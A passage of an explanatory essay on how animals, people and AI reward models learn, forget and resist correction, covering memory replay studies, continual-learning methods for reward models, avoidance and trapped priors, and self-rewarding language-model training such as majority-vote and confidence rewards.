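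In a fear experiment reported in *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation*, Liu, Hall and Wang (2024) gave mice three foot shocks in a chamber, then recorded from the hippocampus for two hours while the mice rested and slept. In seven mice, each large ripple triggered a light that silenced neurons in the amygdala for 150 milliseconds, starting about 10 milliseconds after detection. Another seven received the same light about 160 milliseconds after detection, and eight received no light.

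When returned to the chamber, the mice with immediate silencing froze less than either of the other groups (p = 0.0013 for the overall difference). The delayed group also had its amygdala silenced, so the timing must have mattered. The result is more striking because, in the mice Liu and colleagues recorded earlier, only about 11.5% of the large ripples coincided with activity in the amygdala neurons linked to the fear. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* also cites an experiment in which prolonging ripples improved memory and cutting them short impaired it.

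These results show that activity around ripples helps to store a new evaluation, but forgetting is the loss of old ones. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) could compare new and old evaluations in the same animals. Their rats spent six to eight weeks learning to match six flavours to six places in a maze. When the researchers replaced three or all six flavours, undisturbed rats usually learned the new pairs after one session and a rest.

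During the rests, the researchers disrupted each ripple in four rats with a brief electrical pulse. These rats failed to learn the new pairs over two further sessions but still performed well on pairs that hadn't changed. When the pulse came 200 milliseconds late, the same rats learned normally. After an undisturbed night, the rats also knew the new pairs they had failed to learn, so the disruption had blocked only rapid learning.

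In recordings from other rats in the study, during the rest after the first session with new flavours, activity in the prefrontal cortex favoured the places whose flavour hadn't changed, while activity in the hippocampus favoured the new pairs. About 36 hours later, the prefrontal cortex favoured the new pairs too. Bhattarai and Dragoi suggest that the two regions keep new and unchanged memories apart for a while to prevent interference, which fits the theory that the brain has a fast learning system and a slow one. They didn't test whether memory of the old pairs would have been worse without that separation.

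During non-REM sleep, the pupils of mice repeatedly shrink and widen. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that recent experiences dominated replay while the pupils were small, and older ones tended to return while they were large. Sleep could therefore still mix old and new memories, but in alternating blocks rather than in the random order theorists had suggested.

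Disrupting ripples while the pupils were small impaired the mice's recall of recent memories but, according to NIMH's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, didn't affect what they had learned earlier. Disrupting ripples while the pupils were large, when older memories were replaying, had no effect on behaviour. If replay protects old memories from being overwritten, this disruption should eventually harm them. The experiment doesn't directly support that prediction, though the mice may not have been learning anything that competed with the old memories, or the harm may take longer to appear.

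The separation may also be less tidy than pupil size suggests. *Hippocampal ripple diversity organizes neuronal reactivation dynamics in the offline brain* (Castelli et al., 2025) identified two kinds of ripple. One kind kept reactivating recent experience throughout sleep, while the other drifted from earlier experience towards recent experience. *Cholinergic modulation of neural networks supports sequential and complementary roles* describes a computer model in which REM sleep does the separating instead. Non-REM sleep enlarges the memory traces, and REM sleep then reduces the overlap between them, which is what caused the damage in the bakery example.

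Sleep may protect people's memories from later interference. In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does*, people who reactivated a memory while awake and then encountered interfering material did worse on a second test than on the first. In an earlier nap study, interference after sleep caused no such drop. The difference fits the idea that reactivating a memory opens it to change, but the results come from separate experiments, and the drop was only just significant (p = 0.049).

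### Replay and penalties in networks

The simplest remedy for an artificial evaluator is *replay*, which means mixing old examples into new training. Ibarz and colleagues did this by continuing to train their Atari reward model on its old labels, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling every round's comparisons. Replay takes extra computation. Wolf and colleagues train each round's reward model from the same base network, so with 1,000 new comparisons a round, the fourth model learns from 4,000 and the hundredth would have to learn from 100,000.

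Other methods try to protect old learning without going back to the old data. One idea from neuroscience is that the brain stabilises the synapses that matter most to existing memories. Elastic weight consolidation, published by James Kirkpatrick and others in 2017, restrains a network's important weights in a similar way, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = Σ (λ/2) · F · (θ − θ*)²

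Here θ is a weight's current value, θ* is its value at the end of the old training, and Σ sums over all the weights. F is the Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that affect the old predictions more.

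Bakery A has both the smell and the blue door, so both weights affect its score equally and F can be 1 for each. The table shows where training on bakery B ends if it minimises half the squared error at B plus the penalty.

| λ | Smell | Blue door | A's score (should be 1) | B's score (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

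No value of λ makes both bakeries' scores correct. Lowering the smell's weight and raising the door's by the same amount would leave A's score unchanged, but the penalty is computed separately for each weight, so both changes increase it.

The method works much better when the new place has a feature of its own. Suppose bakery B also has a red sign, which A lacks. The sign's weight has an F of zero, so it can change freely. Training moves it to −1.5 and leaves the other weights at 0.5, which gives both bakeries the right score. Without the penalty, training would lower the smell and sign weights equally, and A's score would fall to 0.25. The penalty therefore helps when a network has spare weights that can distinguish the new case from the old, as large networks often do.

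*Orthogonal gradient descent* removes from each update the part that would change the old predictions. In the original example, A's score depends on the sum of the two weights, so the method can only lower one weight and raise the other by the same amount. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), training on bakery B alone now ends at (−1, 2), which is right for both bakeries. The method must store the direction to protect, but the child doesn't need to visit A again.

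*HPSv3++* (2026) applies this method to a reward model for images. The earlier model, HPSv3, learned from people's choices between pictures, but newer image generators produce pictures unlike the ones it trained on. Simply training it on comparisons of the newer pictures might erase what it had learned from the old ones. The developers therefore used orthogonal gradient descent and switched to a different underlying network, so that the reward model would keep its old preferences while learning new ones.

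Protection is only approximate in a deep network, because the directions that matter shift as the weights change. Each protected example also limits how the weights can change. With only two weights, protecting bakery A leaves one direction for learning, and protecting a second, different bakery would leave none.

### Correcting without touching the old weights

Developers can also put new learning in a separate module. If each bakery had its own set of weights, learning about B could not damage A's score. But the child would need a way to tell which set to use, and nothing she learned at one bakery would help her at another.

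Low-rank adaptation is a compromise that leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small correction to add to it. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but a rank-4 correction has only 8,000. *FLoRA* (2025) adapts a robot's reward model to new human preferences in this style. In a simulated drawer-closing task, it compares the rewards predicted by several adapted models with the true reward, and reports that only its own method learned the new preferences without catastrophic forgetting. This was one fairly simple task, and a chatbot's reward model has to cover a far wider range of behaviour.

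An evaluator can be corrected without changing its weights. Because people's preferences differ and change, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current preferences from examples in its input. Choices alone don't always determine the underlying reward, so the method also uses how long each person took to decide. In many models of decision-making, people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. The paper reports substantial gains in robustness on synthetic data and real human decisions.

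Putting corrective examples in the model's input can't overwrite what its weights contain, but the model goes back to its earlier judgements once the examples are gone. Someone also has to choose examples that represent what people now want.

These methods do not yet produce a reward model that learns for as long as people use it. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (May 2025) described continual learning from rewards as a direction for future work, because most current methods assume a fixed dataset and a reward model chosen in advance. The 2026 papers address only parts of the problem, such as new kinds of image or a change in preferences.

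### Reinforcement learning forgets less

The policy can forget too, and how much it forgets depends on how it learns. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether an attempt succeeded, and there was no KL penalty. They then tested the models on skills that the new training hadn't covered.

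Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old skills nearly intact as they learned a new task. Supervised fine-tuning led to similar performance on the new task, but the models lost much more of what they could do before. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

To find out why, the researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind. Given a 4, the network might at first answer "4" 40% of the time, "2" 10% of the time and an odd digit 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, and because the network already answers "4" four times as often as "2", it tends towards 80% "4" and 20% "2". Supervised fine-tuning in which the label is always "2" pushes the network to answer "2" 100% of the time. Both trained networks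 are perfectly accurate, but the KL divergence from the original network is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after fine-tuning.

This divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing in the small test, and for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. Averaging the divergence over the original model's answers gave the best predictions, but averaging over the new model's answers, as in the example, still gave 93% in the small test. Measures of how far the weights moved accounted for only 34–58%, even when they used the Fisher information to give important weights more influence. This is some evidence against relying on distance between weights, which elastic weight consolidation penalises.

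When the researchers chose the supervised labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't inherently better at preserving what a model knows. They also tested a proposal made that year by Song Lai and others, that reinforcement learning benefits from training on the model's wrong answers. The results depended instead on whether the model learned from its own answers. A version trained only on the model's correct answers still behaved like full reinforcement learning, whereas a method trained on another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

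Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. They don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models, and they didn't study reinforcement learning that reuses answers from earlier versions of the policy, which is common in practice.

The result also applies less directly to evaluators. A reward model learns from labels that someone else supplies, much as in supervised fine-tuning, so it can't benefit from sampling its own answers in the same way. The prediction also relies on the new task having many acceptable solutions that differ on the task itself. Bakery B has only one right score, and every pair of weights that gives that score is indistinguishable there. A developer therefore can't tell from the change in B's score whether the model still scores A correctly, and has to keep some old comparisons to test it on.

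### When a network stops learning

Long training can cause a separate problem called *loss of plasticity*, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new. Retraining on the old labels can usually restore what a network has forgotten, but a network that has lost plasticity learns poorly even from good labels.

One cause is that updates can leave a neuron stuck at zero. The most common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Suppose such a neuron receives a signal between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, signal + b). If updates push b down to −2, the output is zero for every possible signal. Changing b slightly would make no difference, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the neuron as it is. As more neurons reach this state, fewer remain that can learn.

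A strong penalty on changing old weights can look like lost plasticity. With λ at 9 in the table, the evaluator hardly learned about bakery B. But lowering λ would let it learn again, while a neuron stuck at zero needs a new starting value or some other intervention. A developer can test for lost plasticity by training the old network and a fresh one on the same new labels. If the fresh network learns them better, earlier training has probably harmed the old network's ability to learn.

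Wolf and colleagues avoid this kind of accumulated damage by restarting the reward model from the same base each round. Pooling the old labels keeps the restart from causing forgetting. PRIME keeps updating a single reward model without resetting it, though a run of 240 steps is short for detecting such damage. *Sailing by the Stars* lists catastrophic forgetting and the balance between stability and plasticity among the obstacles to continual learning from rewards.

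### Relapse or forgetting

Forgetting and relapse are opposite failures. An animal that stores extinction as a second memory keeps its old evaluation and can relapse to it when the context changes. An evaluator that overwrites its old evaluation can't relapse, but it forgets that evaluation even if it was correct.

| | Correction stored beside the old evaluation | Correction overwrites the old evaluation |
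|---|---|---|
| Old labels were right | The evaluator keeps what it knew and adds an exception | It forgets something true |
| Old labels were wrong | The error can return outside the corrected context | The error is gone |

If the old labels were right, as they were for bakery A, the evaluator should keep them and learn where the new case differs. Replaying old examples does this well, because they stop a correction from spreading too far. Replay also suits reward models that must cover new kinds of answer, since a comparison of two short answers is still correct after the policy starts to write long ones.

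If the old labels were wrong, replaying them reinforces the mistake. Suppose a company's early instructions led annotators to prefer confident answers even when the confidence was unjustified, and 3,000 comparisons reflect this. The company rewrites the instructions and collects 1,000 comparisons of the same kind, in which annotators always prefer the cautious answer. A reward model trained equally on all 4,000, with no information about which instructions applied, will learn to predict a 75% chance that people prefer the overconfident answer. The company should remove or relabel the 3,000 old comparisons and retrain from a base network that wasn't trained on them.

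Pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues partly because their gold model stayed fixed, so every old label was still right in the fourth round. Human preferences are less stable, and a label that was right when someone gave it can be wrong now, for example because users have come to dislike a style they once enjoyed. The old comparison may still be useful if the reward model is given its date or the group of users it came from, but a policy should not be rewarded for satisfying a preference that nobody holds any more.

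An animal rarely knows which of these situations it is in. When the buns stop being sweet, the child can't tell whether she was wrong about the bakery, whether it has changed for good or whether the baker is having a bad week. A developer can often find out, because each label has a record of who gave it and under what instructions. Most real datasets will contain both good and bad labels, so a developer can keep some of what the reward model learned and overwrite the rest. The company could replay its sound comparisons about cooking and travel while deleting the ones that rewarded false confidence.

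## What happens in animals and people when ground truth is rare?

Innate signals such as pain can be scarce for much of an animal's life. A deer meets few wolves and wouldn't survive many bites, so it can't rely on repeated pain to learn which sounds are dangerous. Between these signals, one learned prediction can train another for a while without new ground truth.

### Learning from a prediction

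In *second-order conditioning*, a new cue gains some value by being paired with a cue that already predicts an outcome. Pavlov demonstrated this in dogs. The child from the bakery could learn the same way if she moved to a town where the baker always shuts the shop before she walks past. Each evening she would see its red awning and then smell bread, so the awning could gain value from the smell even though she never gets a bun.

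The smell starts with a value of 1, carried over from her old bakery, and the awning starts at 0. Under the temporal-difference rule, the awning's value moves towards the smell's value. But no sugar follows the smell, so the smell's value moves towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the values change as follows.

| Evenings | Smell | Awning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
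| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At first she grows fond of the awning, though it has never led to sugar. Then the fondness fades, because the smell that supported it is losing value too. If the shop stayed open and she ate a bun on each visit, both values would approach 1. Eating buns at other bakeries would restore the smell's value but might not restore the awning's, since she could learn that the smell of bread leads to buns except where there is a red awning.

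Fear can also spread from one thing to another without a new injury. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. One symbol then came before electric shocks, which people could avoid by pressing a button. They also pressed the button for other symbols in the same group, even though no shock had ever followed them. Learning about danger indirectly helps when a first encounter could be fatal.

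Carpenter and colleagues report that, depending on the study, only 18% to 57.5% of people with a specific phobia can recall a bad experience that caused it. Some of the rest have probably forgotten one. Others may have learned the fear through second-order conditioning, by watching a frightened person or being warned.

### Late signals

A signal that arrives late can still correct a prediction. The psychologist John Garcia showed that rats learn to avoid a taste when illness follows it, even hours later. This is hard to explain if each illness passes value back by only one moment. With a hundred distinct moments between the taste and the illness, the first illness would change the value of only the last moment, and the taste's value would change only after about a hundred illnesses. Rats can learn the aversion from one illness, so some trace of the taste must last until the illness comes.

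Once the rat refuses the taste, it may get no further signal. If the illness was a coincidence, the rat could discover this only by drinking the same thing again.

### Avoidance that prevents correction

Suppose a predator once attacked an animal at a water hole, and the animal now values the water hole at −0.6. The animal avoids any place it values below −0.2, and its learning rate is 0.2. The predator has since left, so a visit is now worth 0. Five safe visits would change the value from −0.6 to −0.48, −0.38, −0.31, −0.25 and then −0.197, just enough for the animal to stop avoiding the water hole.

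If an animal avoids the water hole but ends up there by accident on 5% of the occasions when it could go, it will need about 100 occasions on average to make those five visits. About one such animal in eight would need more than 150, and an animal that never went back would never learn that the place was safe.

The opposite error disappears much faster. If the animal valued an empty feeding place at 0.6, it would go there at every opportunity, and five visits would bring the value below 0.2.

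In a well-known 1953 study of persistent avoidance, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne taught dogs to jump a barrier when they heard a signal that had preceded a strong electric shock. Krypotos and colleagues report that the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shock. *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954) reports that the response continued unchanged through all 200 test trials.

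A dog that jumps in time receives no shock, whether or not the equipment is on. Each jump therefore seems to work, and the dog never finds out what would happen if it stayed.

The leading theory of the time, Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, held that the signal frightens the animal and relief from fear rewards the escape. If so, the dogs should have stopped jumping once they were no longer afraid. But Melzack reports that within about ten trials they were jumping before the bodily signs of alarm began, too early for relief from those signs to be the reward. Most kept jumping long after the signs had disappeared.

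Reinforcement learning can explain this by separating the critic from the policy. The critic learns that nothing bad now follows the signal, which is true as long as the dog jumps, so the dog's fear can fade. The policy keeps producing jumps because a jump never turns out worse than the critic predicted.

Even so, avoidance may not last. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that had received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then gave them a way out and turned off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals left faster and faster, even though there were no more shocks to escape. After 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. The paper's model gives each escape jump a small penalty, so jumping eventually stops being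 worthwhile when it no longer prevents a shock. Solomon's dogs might also have stopped if the test had continued, but the comparison is uncertain because they were a different species and had received a strong shock.

### Safety behaviours

People often stay in a situation they fear but do something to prevent the harm they expect. Psychologists call such an action a *safety behaviour*. For example, a man afraid of fainting in shops might sit down whenever he feels dizzy. He never faints, and concludes that sitting down prevented it.

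Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues reproduced this problem in a laboratory in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009). Volunteers learned that certain stimuli predicted a shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. The researchers then presented one of the feared stimuli without any shocks. Volunteers who could still press the button during this extinction phase stayed afraid of the stimulus, while fear faded in those who could not.

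The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this result if the button press counts as a cue. If the stimulus has a weight of −1 and the press has a weight of +1, the total prediction is zero. No shock comes, so the prediction error is also zero and the stimulus's weight stays at −1. If the press only halved the expected harm, its weight would be +0.5 and the total prediction would be −0.5. The absence of a shock would then produce an error of +0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the stimulus's weight would rise to −0.9.

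*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared safety behaviours that completely prevented the threat with others that only reduced it. In both experiments, complete prevention stopped people from learning that the danger had gone. The paper describes earlier evidence of harm from safety behaviours as inconsistent, and the difference between complete and partial prevention may explain some of that inconsistency.

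A history of avoidance doesn't seem to make later correction harder. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, some rats could step onto a platform to escape a shock, while others received the same shocks as a partner but had no control over them. When the shocks stopped, both groups lost their fear of the cue to a similar extent in all three experiments, including two in which the platform was still available. Fear can evidently fade even when avoidance is still possible, as it did in Solomon's dogs.

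Therapists have often kept patients in a feared situation until they calmed down, on the theory that the relief of leaving early would reward escape. Krypotos and colleagues cite evidence that patients improve about as much if they leave while still afraid. This makes sense if patients benefit mainly from finding that the harm they predicted doesn't happen.

### The hot stove effect

Avoidance can distort opinions even without fear. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the *hot stove effect* after this remark. They propose that people and organisations can seem averse to risk simply because they repeat what has worked and abandon what hasn't.

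In a hypothetical example, 100 people try a new café where each meal is equally likely to be good (+1) or bad (−1). Eating at home is worth 0, so they return to the café only while they value it above 0. They start with no opinion and learn at a rate of 0.2.

After the first meal, 50 people value the café at −0.2 and don't return, while the other 50 value it at 0.2 and go back. Half of those who go back have a bad meal, which lowers their value to −0.04, so they leave too. After two meals, 75 of the original 100 have given up on a café that is no worse on average than eating at home. The rest will also leave eventually, because each will at some point have a long enough run of bad meals.

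These people stop collecting evidence when their opinion is too low and continue when it is too high, so only pessimistic errors last, even though none of them dislikes risk. Workers who had to eat at the café every day would keep collecting evidence, and the values they assign it would fluctuate around 0.

Denrell has offered the same mechanism as an explanation for discrimination and for people's preference for their own group. Someone who has a bad first meeting with a colleague will probably meet him again, because they work together, but after a bad first meeting with a stranger from another group, she can avoid the whole group. Prejudice could therefore arise from ordinary learning, though we can't infer from this how much real prejudice does.

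### Expectations that change pain

An animal that returns to the water hole gets a signal that is independent of its expectation, but expecting pain can change the pain itself. In *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*, Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) taught volunteers to associate cues with symbols for high or low temperatures. They then showed the cues before applying painful heat, whose temperature did not depend on the cue.

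In two experiments, people reported more pain after a cue for high temperature, and their brain responses shifted in the same direction. The pain they felt then influenced how much pain they expected next time. A simple formula shows how this can slow correction:

felt pain = w × heat + (1 − w) × expected pain

Heat and pain are both on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the share of felt pain that depends on the heat. The prediction error is felt pain minus expected pain, which equals w × (heat − expected pain). When w is smaller, the same gap between heat and expected pain produces a smaller error. In the table, a person expects a pain of 70, the heat is always 50 and the learning rate is 0.2.

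| w | Pain felt on the first trial | Pain expected after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 51.6 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 63.4 |
| 0 | 70 | 70.0 |

As long as w is above zero, the error eventually shrinks, so this loop alone can't sustain a false belief forever. Jepma and colleagues also found that people learned more from results that agreed with a cue. They updated more after unexpectedly strong pain if the cue had signaled high pain, and more after unexpectedly mild pain if it had signaled low pain.

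This bias can make the mistake permanent. Suppose the heat is randomly 40 or 60, whichever cue precedes it. For the high-pain cue, a person's learning rate is 0.3 when the pain is worse than expected and 0.1 when it is milder. Her expectation settles around 55, where a 60 raises it by 1.5 (0.3 × 5) and a 40 lowers it by the same amount (0.1 × 15). With the rates reversed for the low-pain cue, she settles around 45, and she could go on indefinitely expecting a difference between the cues that doesn't exist.

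In *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (University of Amsterdam, 2018), Jepma describes a patient recovering from surgery who expects walking to hurt. When it doesn't, he may dismiss this as a coincidence instead of realising that he is getting better. Jepma thinks such learning might contribute to chronic pain, but experiments with brief heat can't establish that.

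A later study, *Pain modulation by self-generated expectations* (Mourkojannis, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), supports the first half of the loop. The researchers asked 42 people to imagine that a coming stimulus would hurt less or more, or to leave their expectations alone. Reported pain differed among all three conditions. Participants may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just imagined, so the brain responses in Jepma's experiments are useful additional evidence.

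In *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2024) describes evidence that placebo effects alter responses as far down as the spinal cord. He also notes that some people stop taking statins, which help prevent heart disease, because they expect the drugs to cause muscle pain and then blame ordinary aches on them. Patients who received the results of a genetic test for higher risk of this side effect became more willing to resume treatment, probably because many learned that they were not at risk.

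Expectations don't change every signal. Clark points out that placebos can reduce pain and stiffness in Parkinson's disease but don't seem to slow the loss of neurons. A patient's sense of improvement could therefore be misleading about the disease, while measuring those neurons would still be informative.

### Trapped priors

In the table's last row, experience has no effect. Byrnes discusses a similar case in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he interprets psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander's idea of "trapped priors" (2021). A prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, and it is trapped if the evidence can't change it.

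Byrnes attributes some of these cases to the "defer-to-predictor" mode of his proposed circuit. If the thought of a spider makes a person's heart race, the racing heart confirms the prediction that caused it, and no innate signal indicates that a garden spider is harmless. Byrnes suggests that the person could meet thousands of spiders and still react the same way.

Such a person would differ from Solomon's dogs, which never stayed to see whether the shock would come. She stays with the spider and isn't bitten, but this doesn't correct her alarm. Many people with phobias have both problems. They usually avoid what they fear, and when they do face it, their alarm isn't corrected.

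Exposure therapy is one of the most effective treatments for anxiety disorders, so most of these fears can't be completely trapped. Byrnes's scheme allows for this, because an innate circuit may eventually override the alarm. Researchers would have stronger evidence for his explanation if they could identify that override and show that exposure fails when they block it. Without such a test, a fear that survives many encounters could also come from safety behaviours or from learning tied to one place.

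### Compassion for people who are absent

A predictor can also preserve a valuable response by not updating. Byrnes proposes that this partly explains why people care about others who are far away. In his account, innate circuits detect human faces, voices and touch, and they train a predictor to recognise when another person is involved. The predictor learns only while those circuits detect someone, but at other times it still responds to thoughts about people and can trigger compassion for them.

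Suppose the predictor gives a response of 0.8 when a woman thinks of a friend who has moved abroad. If it kept learning at a rate of 0.2, each thought of him with no face or voice present would count as a failed prediction, and after ten thoughts the response would fall to 0.09. If updates were paused, the response would stay at 0.8.

Pausing makes sense here because the friend's absence gives no evidence about whether he can suffer, whereas a visit to the water hole without an attack is evidence that the place has become safer.

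Byrnes illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about aliens too distant for him ever to meet. A supernatural being offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys their planet, and promises that nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. He argues that if compassion weakened whenever the other person was absent, people would gradually learn to harm absent friends for their own benefit, and most don't.

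Byrnes's proposal is a hypothesis, and other explanations could account for the same behaviour. A commenter on his post argues that much of morality comes from culture and reasoning instead of innate social instincts. They point out that for much of history people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering daily, yet few objected. Being near someone is not enough to produce compassion. This history doesn't refute the proposal, which concerns when the predictor learns, but culture might also explain why compassion for absent people persists.

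An experiment could test the pause. Volunteers would first get to know a stranger in person, and researchers would measure their response to a written account of the stranger in pain. One group would then read the stranger's name many times while alone, and another would wait equally long without reminders. The names would have to appear without photographs, since a picture of a face might activate the innate detector. Researchers would test both groups again several days later, because people may briefly tire of any repeated thought without unlearning anything. If Byrnes is right, both groups should respond equally strongly. A weaker response in the group that read the names would be evidence against his view, since it would suggest that the predictor had kept learning while the volunteers were alone.

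Equal responses would be weaker evidence, since reading a name may be too dull to change anyone's feelings. Animal experiments could go further if researchers found the innate detectors. Silencing these detectors during a meeting should stop an animal from learning about its companion, even though it could still see and smell the companion normally.

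## Can an AI system supply its own ground truth?

The compassion predictor that Byrnes proposes stops updating when no face or voice is present. By contrast, some training methods for language models keep updating the model without supplied labels, using rewards computed from its own outputs. These methods have produced large gains on mathematics tests, but the gains have usually disappeared in long runs on large sets of questions.

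### Voting on the answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a test's questions without using its answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The reward therefore measures agreement among the model's answers.

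Suppose a model answers a question with "12" 40% of the time, "15" 30% of the time and other numbers the rest of the time. With enough samples, "12" wins the vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that fully optimising the reward for matching the vote, with a KL penalty of weight β, would multiply the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β). Each round of real training raises the odds by a smaller factor, which the table assumes is two.

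| Rounds | Answers "12" | Answers "15" | Chance that eight answers include a "15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 17% |

Training makes the same changes whether 12 or 15 is right, and the reward rises either way. If 12 is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 96%, but if 15 is right, it falls from 30% to 2%. Training also removes the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake. Before training, someone who read eight answers would almost certainly have seen a "15" and had a reason to check. After five rounds, they would usually see none. Expectations of pain can be similarly self-confirming, but the heat on a person's skin still has some influence on what they feel, whereas nothing outside the model influences this training.

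*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round, and checks the answers with an outside tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts a vote only when the majority is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out some of the other answers. A strict threshold should help at the start of the example, when "12" has only 40% of the votes, but by the fifth round "12" would pass almost any threshold.

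Even so, the gains can be large. Zuo and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, the model's individual answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes. The model therefore did more than copy its first set of labels, probably because the votes became more accurate as it improved.

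Voting picked the right answer on AIME only 37% of the time at first, yet Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose 100 answers to a question include 17 votes for a wrong number, 5 for the right one and 78 scattered among other wrong numbers. The rewards for the first 22 answers are wrong, because the 17 get a reward and the 5 don't. But the other 78 correctly get no reward, so 78% of the rewards are right.

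This figure makes the signal look more reliable than it is. When the vote is wrong, every answer that receives a reward of 1 is wrong, and training makes those answers more likely. The gains must come from questions where the vote is right, or from habits that help on other questions.

### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this requirement by rewarding the model's confidence. At each position in an answer, their method compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same chance:

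self-certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability of each one, and Σ sums over all of them. The reward is the average self-certainty over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The formula measures only how strongly the model favours some continuations over others. It doesn't include the right answer or the token the model goes on to choose.

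Zhao and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a test of similar problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained with the correct answers. On a programming test that neither model had trained for, the confidence reward raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct answers left it at 8.5%.

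### Where the gains come from

None of these rewards adds information about the world. If the child from the bakery asked herself 64 times whether the buns were still sweet and answered yes every time, she still wouldn't learn that the shop had changed hands. But a model, like the child, may have information that it doesn't always use. In the worked example, the model already gave the right answer 40% of the time, and training made it do so reliably.

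Some of the gains seem to come from even simpler changes. Before training, one of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models wrote repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of a set of school-level word problems. After training on its own confidence, it solved 71.1%. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from that signal, so it probably learned to write complete answers in the expected form. Zuo and colleagues' smallest model may have improved in a similar way. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average length of its answers to them from 2,339 tokens to 624.

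He et al. trained a small model on one problem at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 of 25 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

Training the model on any one of six problems where the most confident answer was usually wrong made it better at two problems it hadn't trained on. This shows that a model can benefit from becoming more decisive even while training reinforces a particular mistake. However, training had corrected the same two problems in the earlier experiment, so the model was especially likely to improve on them.

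### How long can it last?

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on three sets of mathematics problems using majority votes. The model's peak accuracy on other tests was about double its accuracy before training. For two of the three training sets, this peak matched the accuracy reached by training with correct answers.

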